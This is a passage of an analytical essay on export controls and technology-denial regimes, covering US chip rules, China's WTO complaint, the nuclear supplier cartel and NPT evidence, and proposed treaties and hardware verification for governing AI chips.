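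The US government can answer that these goods depend on American technology, and that a seller may set conditions on the use of what it sells. That is reasonable if the buyer knew the conditions at the time of purchase. But the United States has extended the foreign direct product rule to goods that foreign factories make with tools they already owned. Its November 2026 rule also affects data centres that began renting computing power to Chinese companies when BIS regarded such rentals as outside its rules. An advanced chip factory cannot realistically avoid the conditions by giving up American tools, so its continued use of them is poor evidence of consent, just as joining the WTO is for a weak state with no acceptable alternative.

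Buchanan and Keohane wrote their criteria for multilateral institutions. BIS is an office of one government, but its rules apply in so many countries that the criteria are still useful. Under their presumption about democratic consent, the Chinese government's refusal to consent to chip controls carries little weight because China is not a democracy, although the interests of Chinese people still count. The lack of consent from democracies such as the Netherlands, Brazil and Indonesia matters more, so European objections to American controls on ASML's sales carry more weight than China's protests.

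BIS is more open than the supplier clubs in some ways. It publishes its rules with reasons and accepts comments from anyone, a practice that Buchanan and Keohane suggest international institutions adapt. But the November rule took effect before anyone could comment. BIS also answers to the President and Congress, not to a Malaysian data-centre operator, much as the World Bank answers to someone other than the poor countries it deals with.

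### Security or a commercial lead?

In December 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, said the controls were meant to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights (Jaffe, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 2026). When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it said it was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

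China argues that the real aim of the controls is to keep America's technological lead. It quotes the 2018 export control law, which refers to maintaining American "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". The quotation does not prove a commercial motive, because the law treats this leadership as necessary for national security. But if any technological lead counts as security, almost any control would qualify as a security measure. The argument from harm to others supports keeping chips from the Chinese military, but not stopping Chinese companies from competing.

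The exceptions the US government has made to its controls are better evidence of its aims than its statements are. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In September 2025 the government extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then agreed to pause the rule for a year in return for China easing its export controls on critical minerals.

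The payment is harder to defend than the pause, because it does not make a chip less useful to an army. The pause may have traded one security interest for another, since China's mineral restrictions had disrupted both military and civilian supply chains. Still, both decisions suggest that the administration considers some controls negotiable, which weakens its claim that security requires them.

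Washington does not always relax the rules for the sake of diplomacy. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that it issued the November 2026 rule just as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes China condemning the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

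### China's complaint at the WTO

The security justification may one day face a legal test. China began a WTO dispute (DS615) over the chip controls on 12 December 2022. China relies mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty on trade in goods. Article I requires members to treat one another's trade equally, and Article XI generally forbids them to ban or limit exports.

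In its complaint, China contrasted the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with the about 1,800 covered by international agreements and resolutions. China also told other WTO members that the United States had acted "without any basis in multilateral export control regimes" and had compelled others to follow, according to Third World Network, a Malaysia-based group that follows trade and development. "Multilateral export control regimes" usually means the four supplier clubs. China was thus treating the clubs as a standard for acceptable controls only a year after sponsoring a resolution that criticised closed control arrangements.

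The United States argues that the WTO cannot judge the matter. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, wrote to Taiwan's representative that issues of national security are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution" in WTO disputes. The United States relies on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. It interprets the words "it considers" as leaving the judgement to the member taking the action.

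Czechoslovakia challenged an earlier version of this position in 1949, the year COCOM's founders reached their agreement. An American official had said that US export controls covered goods that would contribute to a country's "military potential", and Czechoslovakia objected that almost anything could. Jaffe finds that the other GATT members were hostile to Czechoslovakia's claim and did little to explain why.

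WTO panels have since rejected the idea that a member can judge everything for itself. In 2019 a panel on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that a member largely decides what its security requires, but that panels can check whether it acted in good faith and whether one of the circumstances listed in Article XXI existed. A 2020 panel on Saudi Arabia's failure to punish broadcasting piracy required a plausible link between the measure and the security interest, and found none. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium duties and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because it had not shown a "war or other emergency in international relations". The Hong Kong panel took this to mean a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

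Jaffe therefore thinks the United States would do better to rely on another part of Article XXI, which covers trade "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". WTO panels have given almost no guidance on this clause. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda has proposed considering how likely an item is to reach the military, how sensitive it is and whether there is military tension. Chips built to military specifications would easily meet this test, but a country restricting ordinary commercial chips would need evidence about where they go. Jaffe cites reports that the Chinese military has obtained commercial Nvidia chips and concludes that controls on them would probably qualify, though he calls the dispute as a whole a "close call".

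A panel that used Ikeda's test would consider how closely the denied goods are connected to the danger, which is roughly the same question raised by the argument from harm to others. The American headquarters test would be hard to defend on this basis, because it applies regardless of what a company uses the chips for.

No WTO panel had taken up China's complaint against the chip controls by April 2026. China has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. WTO rules let a complainant request a panel if consultations fail to settle a dispute within 60 days, so China may value the complaint more as a protest than as a way to get the controls lifted.

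A panel ruling in China's favour might change little, because the United States could prevent it from taking legal effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to begin filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

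## Does consent make technology denial last longer or work better?

Consent seems to help technology denial mainly by reducing the number of states that try to get the technology. Members of the NPT pursue nuclear weapons less often than other states, even after researchers try to account for states that joined because they never wanted the bomb. Once a state wants a forbidden technology, its progress depends more on its own engineers and on how well the suppliers cooperate than on its consent.

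An arrangement can last without keeping the technology from spreading. COCOM lasted more than 40 years while Soviet spies collected much of what it withheld. A short-lived control can also succeed, for example by delaying a weapons programme until a new government cancels it.

### Why suppliers undercut each other

Suppliers of a dangerous technology may all be safer if none of them sells it, but each can profit by selling while the others refuse. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that this competition among suppliers largely explains how nuclear weapons spread.

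In her account, exporting countries care most about their share of the market, and buyers exploit this. A buyer with ten potential suppliers can choose four to compete against each other in 210 different ways. It may not even need to hold an auction, because every seller knows the others are waiting. Competition lowers prices, which leaves the buyer more money for a weapons programme. It also encourages sellers to offer larger reactors, whose used fuel contains more plutonium, and to relax their conditions, because a supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

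Great powers try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by organising suppliers into a cartel. The cartel bans most sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the material for bombs, and requires safeguards on other sales. Gheorghe considers the cartel their best tool, because sanctions, air strikes and threats to abandon an ally are all likely to fail if the target can buy what it needs elsewhere.

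She expects a cartel to work best when there is only one great power, which can put pressure on every supplier. Two great powers can also make one work if their rivalry is mild, since each can police its own allies. With several hostile great powers, each has reasons to undermine the others' controls, and they struggle to agree on how to punish cheats.

This part of the theory fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) better than COCOM. The NSG needed Washington and Moscow to cooperate against third countries, so hostility between them threatened it. COCOM's members were allies, and hostility towards the Soviet Union held them together. Chip controls resemble COCOM in this respect, so worse relations between China and the West could make the controls last longer, provided the allies blame China.

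### One supplier's choice

A repeated game with invented numbers shows when a supplier has reason to keep refusing. Two governments agree not to sell a technology. Each year that both refuse, each gains 6, mainly in security. If one sells anyway, it gains 9 that year, from the profit on the sale plus the security it still has. The other then starts selling too, and from the next year on each gains only 2.

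Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If *w* is 0.5, a gain next year counts half as much as the same gain now. The government is choosing between two streams of payoffs:

- Refusing every year: 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² + ... = 6/(1 − *w*)
- Undercutting now: 9 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + ... = 9 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that refusing is at least as good when 6 ≥ 9 − 7*w*. The agreement therefore holds if *w* is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Most governments are probably that patient.

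Suppose a third country learns to make the technology and sells it to anyone. Refusing to sell now protects the two governments less, so joint denial is worth only 3 a year. If the other payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 9 − 7*w*, so *w* must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. The newcomer might also take some of the undercutter's business, but even if this cuts the one-year gain from 9 to 6, *w* must still be at least 3/4. An outside supplier can therefore break up the agreement without dealing with either member.

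Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If the partner takes two years to notice, the undercutter collects 9 twice, and the required weight rises from 0.43 to about 0.65. COCOM had this problem with Toshiba and Kongsberg, whose sales stayed secret for years.

Buyers' consent can change these numbers. If most potential buyers have renounced the technology, a supplier that undercuts the club will find fewer customers. If this reduces its one-year gain from 9 to 7, the required weight falls from 3/7 to 1/5. Inspectors in the buyer's country also make secret sales easier to discover. A treaty can therefore make a supplier club more stable, even though the club's members make their own decisions.

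The game-theory model exaggerates how easily an agreement collapses. COCOM's members responded to the Toshiba sales with penalties and stricter laws, which harmed them less than ending cooperation would have.

### What happened in the nuclear market

To test her theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She drew on sources in eight languages, including documents from twenty archives. She then compared the competition among suppliers with the number of states that had nuclear weapons.

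Seven states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and had no effective cartel. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, North Korea built nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

India shows how a buyer could exploit the early nuclear market. In 1951 France agreed to work with India on a research reactor, which the French atomic energy commission would control. Indian officials told other Western governments just enough about the talks to worry them. A British official feared that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor and gave India more control over it. That July, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's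 nuclear programme, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay. India later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test with a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology from the United States.

South Korea tried to buy similar technology in the 1970s, when suppliers were starting to coordinate. It sought heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a nuclear weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

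South Korea had ratified the NPT the year before, but it was pressure from the suppliers that ended the plan. Ratification had not ended it because the treaty lets members own reprocessing plants under safeguards. This is the clearest case in Gheorghe's study of supplier cooperation achieving something that ratification had not.

Gheorghe's broader comparison is less conclusive, because only ten states built nuclear weapons in the whole period, and the NPT and IAEA inspections spread during the same years as the NSG. She accepts that all three helped but calls the NSG the key instrument. However, the NSG did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Its guidelines still applied, but US and Soviet pressure on individual suppliers may explain more of the slowdown in proliferation than the NSG does.

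Pakistan remained outside the NSG and supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. Gheorghe treats these cases as evidence that the NSG worked, because neither buyer could find a willing supplier inside it, but they also show that one outside supplier can seriously undermine the group's controls.

### Does NPT membership restrain states?

Statistical studies of the NPT have reached different conclusions. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 of them. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

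The main difficulty is that states chose whether to join. Some had no interest in nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining, and membership did not change their behavior. Others wanted the bomb but joined under pressure or to get civilian technology, and inspections then hindered their weapons efforts. In other states, one government joined and a later one regretted it. Researchers cannot tell from the data which states belong to which group, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it.

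Romania, which later joined the NPT, shows how well a government can hide the temptation to build nuclear weapons. In March 1967, its prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country did not intend to build them because it could not. "If it could, it probably would," he added. Gheorghe found the remark in Romanian archives. A researcher using only public information would have had little reason to count Romania among the tempted states.

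In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve this problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then matching members with non-members that had similar estimates and were alike in other ways. If two countries seemed equally likely to join and only one did, a difference in their later behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a comparison of all members with all non-members.

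By one estimate, a country outside the NPT had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Members were also less likely to succeed in building them.

CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most advanced attempt to measure the NPT's effect but doubts that it fully rules out other explanations. Researchers can match countries only on traits they can observe, so they may miss a government's secret wish for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this and found that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably does restrain some states, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

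Even a perfect estimate of the effect of membership would not isolate consent, because membership also brings inspections, access to nuclear trade and the risk of sanctions for violations. A state might comply because it gave its word or because it expects inspectors to catch it cheating, and the study can't be used to separate these motives. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, but those countries were subject to inspection as well as bound by a promise.

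The benefits states receive for joining also matter. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the NPT and related agreements, and that joining gave them more to lose if they later built a bomb. India received similar help without such a commitment and used it for a nuclear test. These cases suggest that suppliers get more restraint from recipients when they require a commitment before sharing technology.

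The restraint may weaken if other members cheat. In data on nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations recently. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that most states hold back because they expect their rivals to do the same. A treaty can therefore keep all its members while their reasons for complying weaken.

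### Can controls stop a determined state?

The history of the gas centrifuge suggests that supplier controls cannot stop a competent state for long. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that almost any state could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control.

In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp says he and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes, examined the technology they required and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. They concluded that technology had been a real barrier at first but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. The technology had stayed much the same while the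 countries' industries improved.

American officials had early warning of this. Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The company thought even a relatively undeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology secret, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still stole it, the Archive notes.

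Most of the countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb; Kemp's examples include Italy and Sweden. He thinks most of these states valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon, and that many also saw going without one as part of being a responsible country. If he is right, motives now matter more than access to equipment, which strengthens the case for agreements that states want to keep.

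Kemp's history, however, covers only countries that started centrifuge programmes, so it cannot show how many governments never tried because the controls made the task look too difficult. Kemp also says that weaknesses in their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

Montgomery gives more weight to these difficulties in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. A government that gets hold of a design still needs engineers with practical knowledge that the drawings leave out, factories that can make the parts, and managers who can fit the new equipment into the rest of the programme. Meanwhile, other governments try to sabotage the programme or cut off its supplies.

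Khan's network is Montgomery's main example. Khan stole incomplete plans from the European company Urenco for a centrifuge it had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to build this one. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Libya and Iran bought the same troublesome technology from Khan.

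The network also made its customers easier to catch, because they all used the same parts and British and American intelligence agencies learned what to look for. In 2003 the agencies followed parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted. Montgomery considers the spread of these centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, because it slowed the programmes and exposed them. North Korea did better by choosing a superior Pakistani model and making the parts at home, but its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium.

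Montgomery's cases qualify Kemp's argument but do not refute it. A well-organised state can still build a centrifuge alone, and may do so faster than one that relies on smugglers. But controls can push weaker states towards bad designs and unreliable sellers. It is hard to say how much of the delay in Pakistan, Libya and Iran the controls caused, because all three programmes were also poorly managed.

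Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) classes frustration and delay as secondary effects of supply controls, but they can still decide the outcome. South Korea was trying to acquire the means to make a bomb in the 1970s, and a delay of a few years was enough because a new president had given up the effort by 1981. Pakistan's government kept pursuing the bomb, and the country eventually built nuclear weapons.

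### What puts each arrangement under strain

| Arrangement | Main strain | Has it lasted? | Has it stopped the technology spreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Unmet disarmament promises; violations | Since 1970, with one announced withdrawal | Probably reduced the spread, by a disputed amount |
| COCOM | Loss of a common purpose | 1949–1994 | Probably slowed it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exceptions for favoured buyers; outside suppliers | Since 1975 | Restricted sales, but states could build their own plants |
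| Wassenaar | Russia's veto over new controls | Since 1996 | Hard to measure |
| US chip rules | Changes of administration and priorities | Since 2022, with several reversals | Slowed China's access without ending it |

Disappointed states stay in the NPT partly because everyone will suspect that a government that withdraws wants the bomb. CSIS points out that this can hold back even a government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join. Non-nuclear states that feel cheated over disarmament therefore tend to stay and complain, or to sign another treaty alongside the NPT, so the NPT can lose much of its support without losing many members.

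COCOM had no such protection, because its target had never promised anything. Once the members stopped fearing the Soviet Union, they had little reason to continue. Reviving it would require a similar common purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, suggests bringing back elements of COCOM against Russia and China, and thinks all Western countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia would have to take part. It argues that Russian aggression and Chinese military assertiveness have made this more realistic than when Western governments were trying to engage both countries.

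Wassenaar lasts for almost the opposite reason. It requires so little of its members that few have a reason to leave, and Russia can obstruct new controls more effectively from inside. Its survival is poor evidence of success, because deadlock makes the club less useful without threatening its existence.

Unilateral controls don't require consensus, but one government can abandon them as quickly as it introduced them. That risk also gives its partners less reason to help. In the game above, suppose an ally gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 but sees a 10% chance each year that Washington will drop the policy, after which the ally would get 2 a year. This lowers the effective weight to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That is enough to keep the ally refusing while denial is worth 6, but not after an outside supplier has reduced its value to 3.

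The numbers are invented, but the Dutch government faces a similar calculation. It is giving up ASML sales to China while the US government changes its mind about allowing chip sales there. American reversals therefore matter more as China gets better at making its own equipment.

### Chipmaking machines and Chinese production

The restrictions on the most advanced lithography machines avoid most of the cartel problem. Gheorghe notes that a buyer cannot play suppliers off against each other when there is only one, which was almost never the case in the nuclear market. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so only the Dutch government had to agree to stop them reaching China. The Netherlands has blocked these exports since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington policy institute.

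Chinese factories make fairly advanced chips without EUV by using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print with longer-wavelength light through a thin layer of water. The factories expose the most important layers two, three or four times to get finer circuits. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling chips of the "7-nanometre" generation by 2022. Its process for the more advanced 5-nanometre generation costs an estimated 40–50% more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and as few as 20% of the chips may work.

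Writing for AEI, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimated what these machines could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of a suitable type in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion machine sales, so they probably received about 90. One machine can process at least 275 silicon wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it never stops, but a wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs more than 80 of these processing steps, some of them repeated. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that one year's purchases could support several million such wafers.

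This is close to a theoretical maximum. Ninety machines could make about 216 million passes a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each. Repeated exposures and maintenance would lower the figure, although older machines could handle some of the simpler steps. The buyers also need many of these machines to make ordinary chips.

Still, much lower output would be enough for Huawei's plans. AEI reports that the company wants 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for its AI processors in 2026. If a wafer holds 60 dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, roughly 5% of that theoretical maximum. Lithography is therefore unlikely to be the only constraint on China. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory chips and packaging, which joins the parts of a processor together, as the other two bottlenecks.

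Actual production remains small. AEI puts China's capacity at 1–2% of the American-led chip industry's, far below what Chinese AI companies need to serve customers worldwide. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most contained TSMC-made dies that Huawei had stockpiled before American restrictions took effect. The 2026 target depends more on Chinese factories. It does not necessarily mean twice as many processors, because one processor can contain more than one die.

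AEI wants tighter controls on DUV machines, so it has a reason to emphasise what China could produce. Its low estimate of current output is more persuasive because it weakens AEI's own claim that the danger is urgent. Together, AEI's figures suggest that the controls have limited the quantity of Chinese AI chips much more than their quality.

The suppliers were slow to agree on what they would refuse to sell, which gave Chinese companies more time to stockpile. The Netherlands, for example, did not extend its export rules to more DUV machines and to measurement and inspection tools until September 2024.

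### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the value of a delay

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. Investigations such as the one into Megaspeed have uncovered individual cases, but the number of undetected cases is unknown. Rented computing is no easier to measure from outside, because a Chinese company may be using chips that sit legally in a Malaysian data centre. The licence threshold in the November 2026 rule does not show how much computing Chinese companies rent.

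These ways round the controls differ in how long their effects last. A rented chip stays outside China, so the United States can try to cut off the user later. A smuggled chip is beyond its reach but gradually becomes outdated. A lithography machine can produce new chips for years, but it needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides in China. AEI recommends restricting that service because doing so could reduce the value of machines China already owns.

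How much a delay matters depends on how fast chips improve. Suppose the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, and a Chinese company has smuggled in chips that give it 20% of an American rival's computing power. If the rival replaces all its chips two years later for the same money, and the Chinese company adds nothing, the share falls to 10%. If the doubling takes one year instead, the share falls to 5%. These rates are illustrative, and companies usually keep older chips in use, but faster improvement still makes any one batch of smuggled chips matter less.

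A country that wants a basic nuclear bomb doesn't need the latest centrifuge, so a design from the 1960s remains dangerous however much the technology improves elsewhere, and more countries become able to build it over time. Chip controls, by contrast, can keep China behind even as its factories improve, provided the leading companies improve at least as fast. If progress at the frontier slows, Chinese production will catch up more easily.

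China's lack of consent makes this race more expensive for both sides. SMIC and Huawei accept costs and failure rates that would make little commercial sense for a manufacturer that could buy EUV machines. A state that had agreed to go without advanced chips would have less reason to pay these costs. China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer count on buying foreign chips.

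## Could chip controls be put on a treaty footing?

A treaty could offer China, or at least the other countries that buy advanced chips, something in return for accepting limits. Governments already run a treaty and a supplier club side by side for chemical weapons. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several similar arrangements for AI.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty and a club

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for great powers, so the United States and Russia had to destroy their stockpiles. Almost every state has joined. Members open relevant plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and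 colleagues, 2025) reports that members have declared 97 weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

The convention also bars members from selling chemicals on its two most sensitive lists to states that stay out. Manufacturers use one of these chemicals, thiodiglycol, in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. A state that joins accepts inspections and keeps its access to such goods.

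The Australia Group, a supplier club, is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, some of them made with materials from Western companies. Its members coordinate export licensing, and their control lists include goods the convention does not cover, especially equipment.

A German company might receive two orders from a country that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention but not to the Australia Group, one for thiodiglycol and one for a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel that can be used to make pesticides or nerve agents. The convention allows the first sale for peaceful purposes and has no list that covers the vessel. Germany, as a member of the Australia Group, normally requires a licence for both. If another member has recently refused to sell the same buyer a similar vessel, Germany consults that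 member first.

Iran has long led calls to dissolve the Australia Group. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from maintaining restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with one another that are incompatible with its terms. Critics argue that a country that has accepted inspections should not also face controls it had no part in designing. In 1992 the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention, but they still require export licences more than three decades later.

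The club's members reply that the convention forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to check their buyers. Syria's record supports them. It joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out chemical attacks. But this argument justifies questioning a sale more easily than refusing one to a country with a clean record. A chip treaty would probably cause the same dispute, because a country that accepted inspections would expect the suppliers' additional controls to end.

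### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that regulate powerful AI to an agreed standard. He takes the idea from the export rule in Article III of the NPT.

The agreement could start with a small group of countries, because only a few control the essential steps in making the chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three.

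An importing country would have to require the companies that train the most powerful models to notify the government before their largest training runs, assess the risks, protect the models from theft and submit them to safety tests. It would also have to keep track of its advanced chips. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and check that each country applied them, at first through reports and remote monitoring and perhaps later through inspections.

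In return, the country could buy those chips in large numbers. If the agency found that it no longer complied, the suppliers would stop selling to it until it did. Belfield thinks this threat would be effective because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stay competitive by stockpiling them. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since they would cover only about 1 in 400,000 chips.

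Belfield divides the work into four phases:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Companies document every transfer, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors check a random selection of suppliers and data centres.
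3. Manufacturers build in security features. These might confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together or stop a chip that lacks current authorisation.
4. Suppliers withhold the chips from countries outside the International AI Agency's system.

Suppliers could complete the first three phases without asking any importing country, but the result would be a better-enforced version of today's export controls. Only the last phase offers importing countries a bargain they can accept or refuse.

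Belfield acknowledges that such a system would encourage excluded countries to smuggle chips, find ways to train models with less computing power and build their own chip industries. Like the NPT, it could seem unfair because it divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those that are not. Big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions, and China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He answers that the existing controls already shut China out and encourage evasion, whereas his agreement would offer a way back in.

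This answer is more convincing for the Emirates than for China. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls, and American fears of espionage. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most powerful models together, and thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. China would have little reason to see an agency run by the countries in the allied project as neutral.

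### Three other designs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives more attention to what countries would get for joining. Members would regulate powerful AI at home, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement, partly through export controls on chips. The benefits could include subsidised access to AI models, reserved computing power, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in identifying their needs, since many developing countries feel that the IAEA's assistance programmes have fallen short.

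Most states willing to follow the rules could join the arrangement. Those that refused would lose access to advanced chips without their consent, so for them it would work like a supplier club. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look much like a new COCOM at first, though he thinks its members may want procedures to restrain the more powerful ones. He leaves open whether China could join, but warns that excluding it would seriously weaken the arrangement if China succeeded in building its own chip industry.

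A country that received chips or a copy of a powerful model as a benefit of the agreement could leave and keep them. Access to a model running in another member's data centre would be safer for the suppliers because they could end it, but that possibility would make the access less valuable to the recipient.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes denying AI chips to terrorists and "small pariah states". Nobody would ask for their consent or offer them anything in return, so the plan is closer to Security Council Resolution 1540 than to the NPT. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and officials would check that the chips stayed where they should.

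Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage by rivals, rather than a treaty, to deter each great power from a dangerous bid for AI dominance. They would encourage China to guard its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. But they also want inspectors to catch companies that divert chips to China illegally. China might well see little reason to help guard a technology that the United States is trying to keep from it.

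The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California would restrict everyone. They believe AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and want governments to prevent its development until researchers know how to make it safe.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility within 120 days.

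All members would consent to these limits, but they would not have equal power. The United States and China would initially form the executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person every run in the middle range, even one at a data centre in France. Suppliers would normally sell AI chips to members but not to non-members. States that stayed out would therefore lose access to chips without their consent, and could face sanctions or sabotage if they tried to develop superintelligence.

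### What a chip could prove

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a server at a known location. The server sends a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the challenge, the round trip is at most 1,200 km, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and considers this one feasible soon, citing an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

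Proving what a chip has been used for is harder. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari found that more secure meters still needed research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that putting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035.

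Software can also recognise training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. One system identified it correctly 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested such systems against an operator who tries to disguise the work. An operator could also split a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP into 58 runs of 10²² each.

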